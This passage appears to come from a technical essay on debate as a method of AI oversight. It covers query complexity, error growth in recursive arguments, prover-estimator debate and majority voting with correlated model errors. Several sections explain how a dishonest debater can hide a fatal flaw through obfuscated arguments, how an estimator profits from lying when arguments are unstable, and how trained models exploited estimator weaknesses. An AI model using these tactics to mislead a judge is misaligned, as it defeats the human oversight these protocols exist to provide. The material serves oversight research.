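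The theorem shows that a good honest strategy exists, but not that training will find it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies the same protocol as a game, with strategies scored by A's chance of winning. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, ask how debaters could learn to give correct answers when they do not know the judge in advance. In their model, the debaters see only the judge's verdict on each debate, never the true answer. Let D be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case with a judge who is always right. If the judge gets k debates wrong, then on some problems every learner makes at least order kD mistakes.

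In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, the number of mistakes exceeds k by only about √(kD) + D, with D now the corresponding measure of difficulty for that setting. For D = 10 and k = 100, that is about 140 mistakes, compared with about 1,000 for debate, ignoring constants. Lechner and colleagues also construct a case where debaters who oppose each other can be wrong on half of all questions, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. These are worst cases, and realistic judges may be easier to learn.

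Another requirement is a written argument that people could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* concedes that this may be impractical. A model may have learned a shortcut from its training data, and justifying it in steps a person could judge would take an argument as long as the data itself. Recursive debate is meant to avoid writing out the whole argument, but it has its own problems.

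Finally, the protocol treats the raters' judgments as correct. If 95% of raters wrongly reject every trial without a separate control group, the protocol counts 0.95 as the right figure for such a trial, and a debater who understands the trial's design and states 0.05 loses. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which has a person check a single model's claims, allows for the checker's mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out, and someone has to supply both rates for each application.

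### How much of a debate the judge has to read

The judge has to find the disputed question in the transcript as well as answer it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how much the judge must read for problems that involve no human judgment. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits, counting both the input and the transcript, that a judge must read to decide every debate correctly.

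Suppose a circuit of s logic gates, each with two inputs, solves the problem. A writes down the value of every gate, and B names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads log₂ s bits for the gate's name and 3 more for its claimed value and two inputs, which is about 23 bits in total for a million gates.

No judge can manage with many fewer bits. A judge who reads q bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach fewer than 2^q different positions across all possible runs. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read about 20 bits. Choosing positions at random saves at most three bits, even if the judge is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

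The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. If a debate needs a judge who reads everything and calculates for a long time, A can write out that calculation too, and B can point to one faulty gate in it. This leads to the main theorem, which says that any problem debate can decide with a polynomial-time judge can also be decided by debate with a number of queries proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. The paper gives a figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, and this is close to the minimum. If the circuit had a trillion gates, the bound would be 43.

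These results assume that the judge reads every bit and checks the gate correctly. If the judge instead misread each bit independently 1% of the time, all 23 readings would be right in 79% of debates, and all 43 in 65%. Random error would therefore grow with the logarithm of the computation's size, far more slowly than it would over a full run, and reading each bit several times would remove most of it. A systematic error would do more damage because the debaters choose where the judge looks. If the judge always misjudged one particular gate in a million, a dishonest B could name that gate in every debate and win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of human judgment on the number of queries as an open problem.

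## How errors pass from subclaims to conclusions

The debates described so far start from a complete transcript, which may be far too long to write. A recursive debate treats the argument as a tree instead. The main claim rests on a few subclaims, each subclaim rests on a few more, and the debaters write out only the branch they disagree about. An error at the bottom passes through every level above it before reaching the conclusion, and can grow or shrink at each level.

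### Error growth in a tree

Suppose a conclusion rests on q subclaims, each of those rests on q more, and so on for d levels. The claims at the last level, called *leaves*, are simple enough for a person to judge. There are T = q^d leaves, or 1,000 if q = 10 and d = 3. If an error of ε in the probability of every subclaim causes an error of at most λε in the claim they support, then an error of ε in every leaf causes an error of at most λ^d·ε in the conclusion.

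Errors grow fastest when a claim needs all its subclaims. If all q subclaims are true and the judge wrongly rejects each with probability ε, the chance of at least one rejection is at most qε, and very close to that when ε is small. Errors therefore grow by a factor of λ = q at each level and q^d = T over all d levels, so arranging the argument as a tree does not contain them. A review that declares a literature sound only if 1,000 studies all pass is just as fragile if the model first checks the studies in groups of ten.

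| λ | Total factor for 1,000 leaves (3 levels of 10) | Total factor for a million leaves (6 levels of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.016 |

A λ above 1 does much less harm here than in a chain of T steps, because the exponent is the depth of the tree, which grows only with the logarithm of T. With q = 10, the total factor stays below √T if λ is below √10, or about 3.2.

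### Stability

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* formalizes a limit on λ. In the 2025 version, an argument is *(ε, ρ)-stable* if changing the probabilities of the subclaims by less than ε always changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε. ρ has much the same role for a single claim as the Lipschitz constant K has for a whole plan.

Suppose the caffeine review accepts a claim if the judge finds at least two of its three subclaims true, and the judge misjudges each subclaim independently with probability 0.1. If all three are true, the review wrongly rejects the claim only when the judge misjudges at least two, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. If three such claims support another claim by the same rule, the probability of wrongly rejecting that claim is 0.0023.

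Suppose two subclaims are true and one is false, and the judge always recognizes the false one. The majority is then correct only if both other judgments are right, so the error rises to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. (It is 0.17 if the judge also misjudges the false subclaim 10% of the time.) If every level has the same two-to-one split, the error is 0.34 after two levels and 0.57 after three. Both cases use the same rule, so whether errors shrink or grow depends only on the margin.

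Errors can also come in pairs. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects two of three true subclaims with probability 0.15, choosing the pair at random, and otherwise rejects none. Each subclaim is still wrong with probability 0.1, but the majority is now wrong with probability 0.15, compared with 0.028 if the errors were independent. The 2025 definition did not properly account for such patterns because it limited errors in conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the second subclaim is true given that the first is false. This caused an error in the main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed.

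The revised version of July 2026 limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for every ε and however the errors depend on one another. To find ρ, look for the sets of subclaims whose joint reversal would reverse the conclusion, and spread the errors over those sets as evenly as possible:

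- If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims and all are true, reversing any one is enough. An error rate of 0.1 on each can make the conclusion wrong every time, so ρ = 10.
- If the claim needs only six of ten and all are true, it takes five reversals, so each subclaim has to be wrong half the time, and ρ = 2.
- If two thirds of a large literature supports a drug, a quarter of the supportive studies have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4.
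- If 50 of 99 papers support a claim, one reversal is enough, and ρ = 50.

Complexity theorists call this number the *fractional block sensitivity*. It is at least 1 whenever the conclusion depends on the subclaims, because errors could hit every subclaim in a decisive set at once. The revised condition therefore does not account for how independent evidence can shrink errors from one level to the next.

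### Errors in a tree of book summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built an early tree of this kind in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, splitting an average book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then combined 10 to 13 summaries at a time into summaries of longer stretches of the book, repeating this until one remained, usually at the third round. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level. Reading and summarizing an entire book would have taken them more than 50 times as long as one of these tasks.

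For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and over 15% scored a 5, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than those written by people. Scores for whole books were also significantly lower than scores for any of the separate tasks. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, since errors from every level affect the final score.

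Ratings also overstated how well the model did on the separate tasks, because raters compared each summary only with the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of earlier summaries, so a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake could get full marks. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. Only the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, and the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Someone rating the next summary up would have had no way to notice this mistake.

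Other errors put too much emphasis on minor details. These should drop out as summaries of a book's parts are combined into higher-level summaries, but in the best summary of Barack Obama's memoir from a model trained only by imitation, two of the eight sentences were about a woman named Laura who had breast cancer.

Errors lower in the tree also made the human feedback worse, because raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training on the whole tree produced no better book summaries than training on one small branch, and the last large model trained on the whole tree was worse than the one before. Poor feedback may be the cause, but Wu and colleagues could not rule out a bug or chance differences between training runs.

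One proposal is to let raters consult the original text when the summaries are confusing or contradictory. Debate applies the same idea by having an opponent point out where to look, but the opponent first has to find the mistake.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. For example, RSA-2048 is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can claim that it has no factor below some value X and none above it, with X chosen so that a factor seems equally likely on either side. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false but cannot tell which.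 If they could reliably pick the false claim each time the range was split, they could factor the number.

The trick works without cryptography. To defend a false claim F, a debater can choose any statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". In formal logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of the two assertions is false whether or not A is true. With suitable new statements, the debater can defend each assertion in a similar way, which leaves one false claim among four. After ten levels, one claim among 1,024 is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

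Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in debates between people about physics questions, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. Their first judges, recruited online, often paid little attention. The researchers replaced these judges with people who passed a test of critical reasoning but could not answer all of an easier set of physics problems. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they studied.

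The honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half the tree written out. At the leaves, the debaters' largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. They published examples but no error rates for the judges, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is hard to say how common the problem would be.

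A judge who checks a few leaves cannot easily tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one, because nearly every claim in the obfuscated argument is also right. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search at random, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. Stability is a precise version of the second condition.

### Prover-estimator debate

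In earlier recursive debates the opponent had to name the false subclaim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the opponent, called the *estimator*, an easier job, which is to state how likely each subclaim is. The debater who makes the argument, the *prover*, then has to say where those probabilities are wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw, the estimator wins. In the revised version the debate runs as follows:

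1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator states a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small initial reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
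4. A random draw picks one combination, and the rule that links the subclaims to the claim then makes the claim true or false. The prover gains if the result differs from the earlier estimate in the direction it predicted, and loses if the difference goes the other way. It neither gains nor loses if it called the estimate about right.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 on it with the stakes multiplied by ρ.
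6. At a leaf, a person's judgment replaces the random draw, and the debate ends.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. Until the last round, the rewards depend only on whether the estimator's probabilities at one level agree with those at the next. A false estimate must therefore lead to a contradiction, either between two levels or with the person's judgment in the last round. The stakes grow so that the prover's reward for exposing the contradiction exceeds any earlier losses.

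### How an unstable argument shelters a false estimate

Suppose a tree has three levels of ten subclaims, and the conclusion and everything below it are true. The estimator lies by giving the conclusion a probability of 0. To avoid a loss in the next round, it must give the subclaims probabilities that also imply that the conclusion is false.

If the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, the estimator can give each one a probability of 0.9, as if exactly one were false and each were equally likely to be the one. Each of these probabilities is only slightly wrong. When the prover picks a subclaim, the estimator gives each of the ten claims below it a probability of 0.99, as if there were a 10% chance that exactly one of them is false. The same step gives each leaf a probability of 0.999.

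If the conclusion needs only six of the ten subclaims to be true, the estimator has to say that five are false. Each subclaim then gets 0.5 on average, which makes the lie much easier to expose.

| Rule at every level | Conclusion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Leaf | Prover's gain at the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must be true | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| At least six must be true | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

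Suppose the protocol uses ρ = 2, which is right for the six-of-ten rule. The stakes are then 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1, and the initial reward is 1/16. An honest estimator would give the conclusion a probability of 1, so the prover would earn only the initial reward, and the estimator would lose that 0.0625. The estimator can avoid this loss by lying, but under the six-of-ten rule it would then lose 0.125 at the leaf, so it does better by being honest. If the argument needs all ten subclaims, the estimator loses only 0.001 by lying, so it does better to lie, and the prover earns almost nothing despite telling the truth throughout.

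Setting ρ to 10 makes the lie unprofitable again, because the initial reward falls to 0.0001 while the loss at the leaf is still 0.001. But it also guarantees an honest prover only 0.0001. In general the guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), and the paper estimates that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. That is about 8 debates for the stable argument and 1,000 for the unstable one, where debate is no better than checking leaves at random.

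Even with a stable argument, the guarantee holds only if the prover has the right answer to every subclaim that could come up. The prover also needs reasonably accurate probabilities to pick the right subclaim.

### Why a false claim gains nothing from instability

The protocol needs stability only for completeness, so that true claims can win, and not for soundness. Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims. One subclaim is false, but neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each subclaim 0.9. Whichever subclaim the prover picks has a 0.9 chance of being true, which matches the estimate, so the prover gains nothing on average by predicting that the estimate is too high or too low.

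Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing code that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are. The reviewer can refuse to trust it without finding a single bug. The drawback is that an estimator may also reject correct code if it wasn't written or tested in a way that makes its correctness easy to support.

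The theorem limits the prover's average payoff to the share of questions it answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. The proof starts with an estimator that gives every combination of subclaims the same probability. If a test within the prover's abilities can distinguish draws from these probabilities from the true answers, the proof adjusts the probabilities so that the test fails, then repeats the process. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left, so the prover cannot use any remaining error to increase its payoff.

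Each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out this construction in practice. It proves that a good estimator of limited size exists but doesn't give a way to train one. The size also grows as 2^(3q) for q subclaims, a factor of 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so real debates would probably have to divide long lists of evidence into small groups, which adds levels to the debate.

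False answers earn clearly less reward than true ones only if η is well below 1/ρ^(d+1). The estimator's size grows as 1/η², and so as ρ^(2d), while the full argument has q^d leaves. Ignoring constants, the estimator needs less computation than checking every leaf only if ρ is below √q. A majority of three subclaims meets this condition when all three are true, since ρ is then 1.5 and √3 is about 1.7, but not when two are true and one is false, since ρ is then 2. The condition for saving human effort in debates over a full transcript was very similar, with K below √T.

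The proof also assumes that the estimator can use anything the prover can compute. In the comments on the post, Irving says that this assumption fits two copies of the same model, but that a stronger or very different prover could make arguments the estimator cannot defend against.

### Which arguments are stable enough

Barnes replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving that the technical work was impressive but should not greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She read the 2025 definition as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. On that reading, the definition excludes "any argument structure where errors can accumulate," including every proof that needs all its steps. She did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

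Irving agreed with her general assessment. Jacob Pfau, a coauthor of the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, thought the result should still change many people's minds, because it showed that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem, since one can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. This seems a fair point about the theorem's main promise. The theorem's practical value depends on how many true claims survive, which it does not establish.

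Her objection still mostly applies under the revised definition. A proof with q necessary steps at each level now counts as stable with ρ = q, so the theorem covers it, but the debate then has no advantage over random checking.

The paper's answer is that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in the proof-checking language Lean, and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science. This would deal with most of mathematics, but a contract fits neither group, because every clause has to be right and no proof checker can decide whether a clause is fair. Pfau suggests experiments on another hard case, in which debaters argue over whether a textbook's proof uses a particular theorem, and the debaters can see the proof but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, and it is unclear what would count as independent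 evidence about the textbook.

Arguments from evidence can have unstable points too. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, states that "most computations in practice will involve at least one non-stable point". Its example is specifying the question before gathering evidence. If the caffeine researcher wants to know about long-term memory but the model interprets the question as one about exam scores, even a hundred good trials cannot correct the conclusion. The theorems assume that everyone, including the estimator, knows about these unstable points. AISI considers this assumption unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It expects accidental mistakes to do less damage there than deliberate ones, and asks for a proof that avoiding only the deliberate ones requires less stability.

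Under the revised definition, one such point does fairly little harm. A conclusion that needs both the right reading of the question and a sufficient body of evidence has ρ = 2 at that step, compared with 4 for a two-thirds majority. But the prover also needs a stable argument that the reading is right.

Later work suggests that instability also limits other protocols. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a better protocol for the same class of problems, and proves that no protocol that uses human judgment only as a black box can outperform it on any particular problem. The proof also relies on fractional block sensitivity.

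Training may be a greater obstacle. In theory, the estimator should get several updates for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a nearly optimal opponent. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator games with reinforcement learning, and the models did not settle on honest play. Some learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, and others reached equilibria in which the debate carried no useful information.

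## When repeated judgments cancel errors

When a plan has no margin for wrong answers, a designer can often create one by asking for each judgment several times and taking the majority answer. In the fragile caffeine review, which rejects a whole literature over a single flawed study, one careless rater could then no longer change the verdict, because most of the raters who saw the same study would have to make the same mistake. This takes little extra work if raters make their mistakes independently, but it can fail completely if they do not.

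### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics*, John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable computer from parts that sometimes fail. He assumed that each part, or *gate*, gives the wrong output with a fixed probability f, independently of everything else. He thought it much more realistic to let failures depend on one another and on the machine's state, but he kept the simpler assumption.

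One of his examples is a memory that stores a single yes or no by feeding a gate's output back into it. If the gate has a probability f of error in each cycle, the amount by which the memory's chance of being right exceeds 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2f each time. With f = 0.001, a memory that starts out right has only a 57% chance of being right after 1,000 cycles.

His remedy was to build three copies of each part of the machine and pass their outputs through a gate that takes the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority gate's output is wrong with probability

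f + (1 − 2f)(3η² − 2η³)

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong, and the rest of the formula accounts for failures of the majority gate. With f = 0.01, repeated voting keeps the error at about 0.0103, no matter how many layers the machine has. If the copies' errors are not independent, von Neumann could guarantee only an upper bound of f + 3η, which grows at every layer.

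Voting stops working when f, the probability that a gate fails, reaches 1/6. If the copies are only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, a perfect majority of three multiplies their small advantage by 1.5, but the majority gate's own failures multiply it by 1 − 2f. The advantage grows only if 1.5(1 − 2f) is above 1, which requires f to be below 1/6. Hajek and Weller (1991) proved in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that no other arrangement of three-input gates does better, at least in circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Below 1/6, such circuits can compute any yes-or-no function with an error probability that stays below one half by a fixed amount, provided that every gate fails with exactly the same known probability. If f is only an upper limit on the failure rate, Hajek and Weller could show only that the threshold lies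 between 0.084 and 1/6.

The threshold rises with the number of inputs, from 0.23 for five to 0.27 for seven, and approaches one half as the number grows. Evans and Schulman (2003) proved the formula for these values in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*.

These limits exist because the gates that count the votes are as unreliable as the gates that produce them. When people answer questions and a computer counts the answers, the counting is almost error-free. Voting then works with any judge who is right more than half the time on every question. The stricter limits matter again if a fallible judge combines the answers, for example when a language model reads three reviewers' reports and decides between them. The result is then no more reliable than that last decision.

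### How many votes a long computation needs

Suppose a judge gives the right answer with probability p, which is above one half, and the machine collects r independent answers to each question. Any particular sequence of answers in which at least half are wrong has probability at most (p(1 − p))^(r/2). There are 2^r possible sequences, so

P(majority is wrong) ≤ (4p(1 − p))^(r/2)

This is a form of the *Chernoff bound*. The quantity 4p(1 − p) is below 1, so the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of votes. The chance that any of T majorities is wrong is at most T times as large. To keep it below δ, it is enough to collect

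r = 2 ln(T/δ) / ln(1/(4p(1 − p)))

votes per step. The length T appears only inside a logarithm. The table gives the number of votes per step that keeps the chance of any wrong majority below 1%, rounded up to an odd number.

| Judge is right | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 565 | 903 |
| 80% | 53 | 83 |
| 90% | 23 | 37 |
| 99% | 9 | 13 |

For a judge who is right 80% of the time, a computation a thousand times as long needs only 30 more votes per step. Going from 1,000 steps to 1 million raises the votes per step from 53 to 83 under the bound, or from 41 to 71 by exact calculation. Under the bound, the total grows slightly faster than T, from 53,000 votes to 83 million.

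Voting also makes the plan less sensitive to small changes in the raters' accuracy. If their accuracy drops from 80% to 79%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 majority decisions, each based on 53 votes, is wrong rises only from about 0.05% to 0.14%. A shift of 0.01 on every question therefore moves the final answer by about 0.001, even if the plan needs every step to be right.

Questions that divide the raters almost evenly need far more votes. If 51% of raters give one answer, a 1,000-step computation needs about 58,000 votes per step. With fewer votes, the majority is more sensitive than a single rater to small shifts in opinion, because at even odds a majority vote of 53 raters multiplies a small shift by about 5.8. Two competent panels whose raters answer yes 49% and 51% of the time hardly differ on a single vote, but with enough votes their majorities give opposite answers almost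 every time.

A majority vote also changes what the machine computes. If three quarters of raters see a clear flaw in a study, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat 0.75 as the correct answer, so the study should pass in a quarter of runs. If each run instead takes a majority vote of many raters, the study almost never passes. Rejecting it so consistently is reasonable if the raters who saw no flaw missed something, but less so if they weighed the same facts differently.

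### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves would have essentially no chance of getting them all right without voting.

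The MAKER system uses a separate call to a language model for each move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. It receives nothing else from the run, so a long history can't degrade its answers.

For each move, the system collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one rival, the right answer wins with probability

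p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 2, about one move in a million goes wrong, and the run succeeds about 35% of the time. With k = 3, about one move in a billion goes wrong, and the run succeeds 99.9% of the time. Even a run of about 50 million moves would have a 95% chance of success with k = 3. As with a fixed number of votes, the required k grows with the logarithm of the run's length.

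Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and gpt-4.1-mini, a small model not trained to reason at length, and the system made every move correctly. Each move needed at least three replies, for a total of more than three million. Few moves needed many more than three, so nearly all the cost came from the first three replies. A more capable model would have cost thousands of dollars more even if it made no errors, because it would still have had to answer a million times.

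This result depends on splitting the task into single moves. If each reply had to contain 1,000 moves and the model got each move right 99% of the time, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct. Under the paper's cost formula, solving the puzzle in 1,000-move blocks would cost more than 10,000 times as much as solving it move by move.

The system also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About 1 in 1,000 short replies was wrong, and the error rate rose to around 10% beyond about 700 tokens. Long replies were too rare to affect the average much, but they were a sign of errors that recur on the same move. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. The number was much higher when the system kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding such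 replies reduced it.

One move still took 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong replies, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was actually disk 2. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg. Two of the competing answers contained this illegal move but listed the resulting position differently, so the system counted them separately, which probably helped the correct answer win. Meyerson and colleagues cite the episode as a reason to develop better ways of making errors independent.

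The puzzle is well suited to voting. The strategy in the prompt determines the one correct next move from every position, and it is always clear whether two replies agree. The researchers knew every correct answer in advance, so they could measure the model's error rate on a sample of moves and choose k before the full run. Most errors were slips that a second attempt did not repeat, and in two runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. In a literature review, by contrast, the next question may depend on a debatable answer, two reasonable summaries of a study may be worded differently, and nobody has the correct answers for a test run. Human raters and language models also often repeat one another's errors on questions of judgment.

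### Independent evidence in place of repeated votes

If most raters hold the same misconception, asking more of them the same question only repeats the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes voting over different pieces of evidence instead. Suppose the caffeine review depends on whether a trial assigned its students at random. A rater could check the published description, the plan the researchers registered beforehand, the university's records, or how similar the two groups were at the start. Each piece of evidence gives rise to a separate question, and the majority of the answers decides the original one.

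The 2025 version of the paper calls a problem *s-supported* if every judgment it requires has s supporting questions of this kind. A judge must answer each question correctly with probability at least 1 − ε/4n, even given the answers to the others, where n is the length of the input and ε is the size of error that the argument has to tolerate. For a million-bit input and ε = 0.08, the judge can answer each question wrongly only about twice in 100 million times. The paper notes that a fixed accuracy such as 2/3 would also suffice if s were larger by a factor of order log(n/ε), again because independent errors cancel exponentially fast.

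Theorem 8.3 concerns arguments that would take n^c steps to check in full. If s is at least of order c^d, replacing each judgment by a majority over its s supporting questions gives an argument with about d levels that is stable, with errors at most half as large at each level as at the one below. The new argument reaches the same conclusion as the original, except with probability at most ε/4n. In the example with a million-bit input, d is 2, so for c = 2 the number of supporting questions is of order 4, ignoring constants. (Under the paper's revised definition of stability, which allows errors to fall in the worst possible pattern, no argument can guarantee that they halve.)

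This method makes safety depend on a new assumption, that the supporting questions are independent. Prover-estimator debate on its own needs stability only so that true claims can win. But once a vote replaces the original judgment, the debate is about the outcome of the vote. If the questions are not independent, the majority may be wrong, and an honest debate will then establish the wrong answer. In the caffeine example, the same scientist may have written both the article and the registered plan, so a false statement in one is likely to appear in the other.

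### How correlation limits the number of votes

Suppose n judges answer a question, and the *error correlation* between any two of them is γ. If the errors were independent, the variance of the average answer would be 1/n of the variance of a single answer. With correlation, it is (1 + (n − 1)γ)/n of that variance. The panel's average is therefore as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent judges. This is the *effective number of votes*, and it never exceeds 1/γ, however large the panel.

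| Judges | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2.6 |

If each judge is right 80% of the time, a 1,000-step computation needs 53 independent votes per step, and a million-step computation needs 83. If the judges' errors are correlated at γ = 0.01, matching those votes would take about 112 judges per step for the shorter computation and about 480 for the longer one. At γ = 0.1, no panel of any size could match even 53 independent votes.

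The formula is only a rough guide to how often a majority is wrong, because that depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their correlation. Suppose judges are wrong 10% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Across all questions γ is about 0.06, so the formula limits the effective number of votes to 16. But judges are more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so with enough votes the majority is almost always right.

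Now suppose all the judges are wrong on the same 1% of questions and their errors on the rest are independent, with the same overall error rate of 20%. Here γ is lower, at about 0.04, and the limit is higher, at 25 votes, but no number of votes brings the error below 1%. A plan that needs 1,000 right answers therefore has less than one chance in 20,000 of getting them all. The share of questions that most judges get wrong matters most in a long computation, and a single correlation does not determine that share.

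### How much judges' errors have in common

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number of votes for a panel of nine language models from seven developers. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered the same question for each of 1,000 pairs, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

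The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and 94% in Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error profiles. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9% of the time.

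Shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel and the simulation. Choosing models from different developers helped little, since two models from the same developer had only slightly more similar errors than two from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Giving more weight to the more accurate models hardly changed the result. In a test where the models had to pick the better of two answers to a user's request, the nine models were worth 2.0 votes. The best single model scored 95.5% on that test, compared with 92.7% for the panel.

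People also disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

Other work finds the same pattern on factual questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. If the models had picked wrong options at random, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them. Instead the share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. (A few of these questions may have a mistake in the answer key.)

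*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared larger sets of models, one of them with 349. In one case, models from Google and the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If that trend has continued, a second model is less likely to catch the mistakes that better models still make.

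People's errors have much less in common than the models' errors, though they are far from independent. Kohli estimates that ten human answers are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of questions. That is about twice as many as the nine models were worth, and it corresponds to a γ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. These figures probably understate how much people's errors have in common, because Kohli treats the majority answer of the hundred annotators as correct, so a misconception that most of them share is not counted as an error.

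The Cochrane ratings of physical therapy trials allow another rough estimate. One panel rated 66 of 108 trials high risk, and the other only 31. Suppose each panel's share is the chance that any one of its members rates a typical trial high risk, and that reviews are assigned to panels at random. The verdicts of two raters on the same panel then have a correlation of about 0.1. By the formula, any number of raters from one panel is worth at most about nine raters drawn independently from the two panels.

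### Why querying the judges cannot establish independence

Suppose 95% of raters say that a trial is sound. The trial may be sound, with 5% of raters making independent mistakes, or it may be flawed in a way that 95% have never learned to recognize. Both cases produce the same answers, so no number of further queries can tell them apart. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* warns that calls to the oracle cannot verify whether a problem is s-supported. Verifying that requires outside knowledge, such as what causes the errors.

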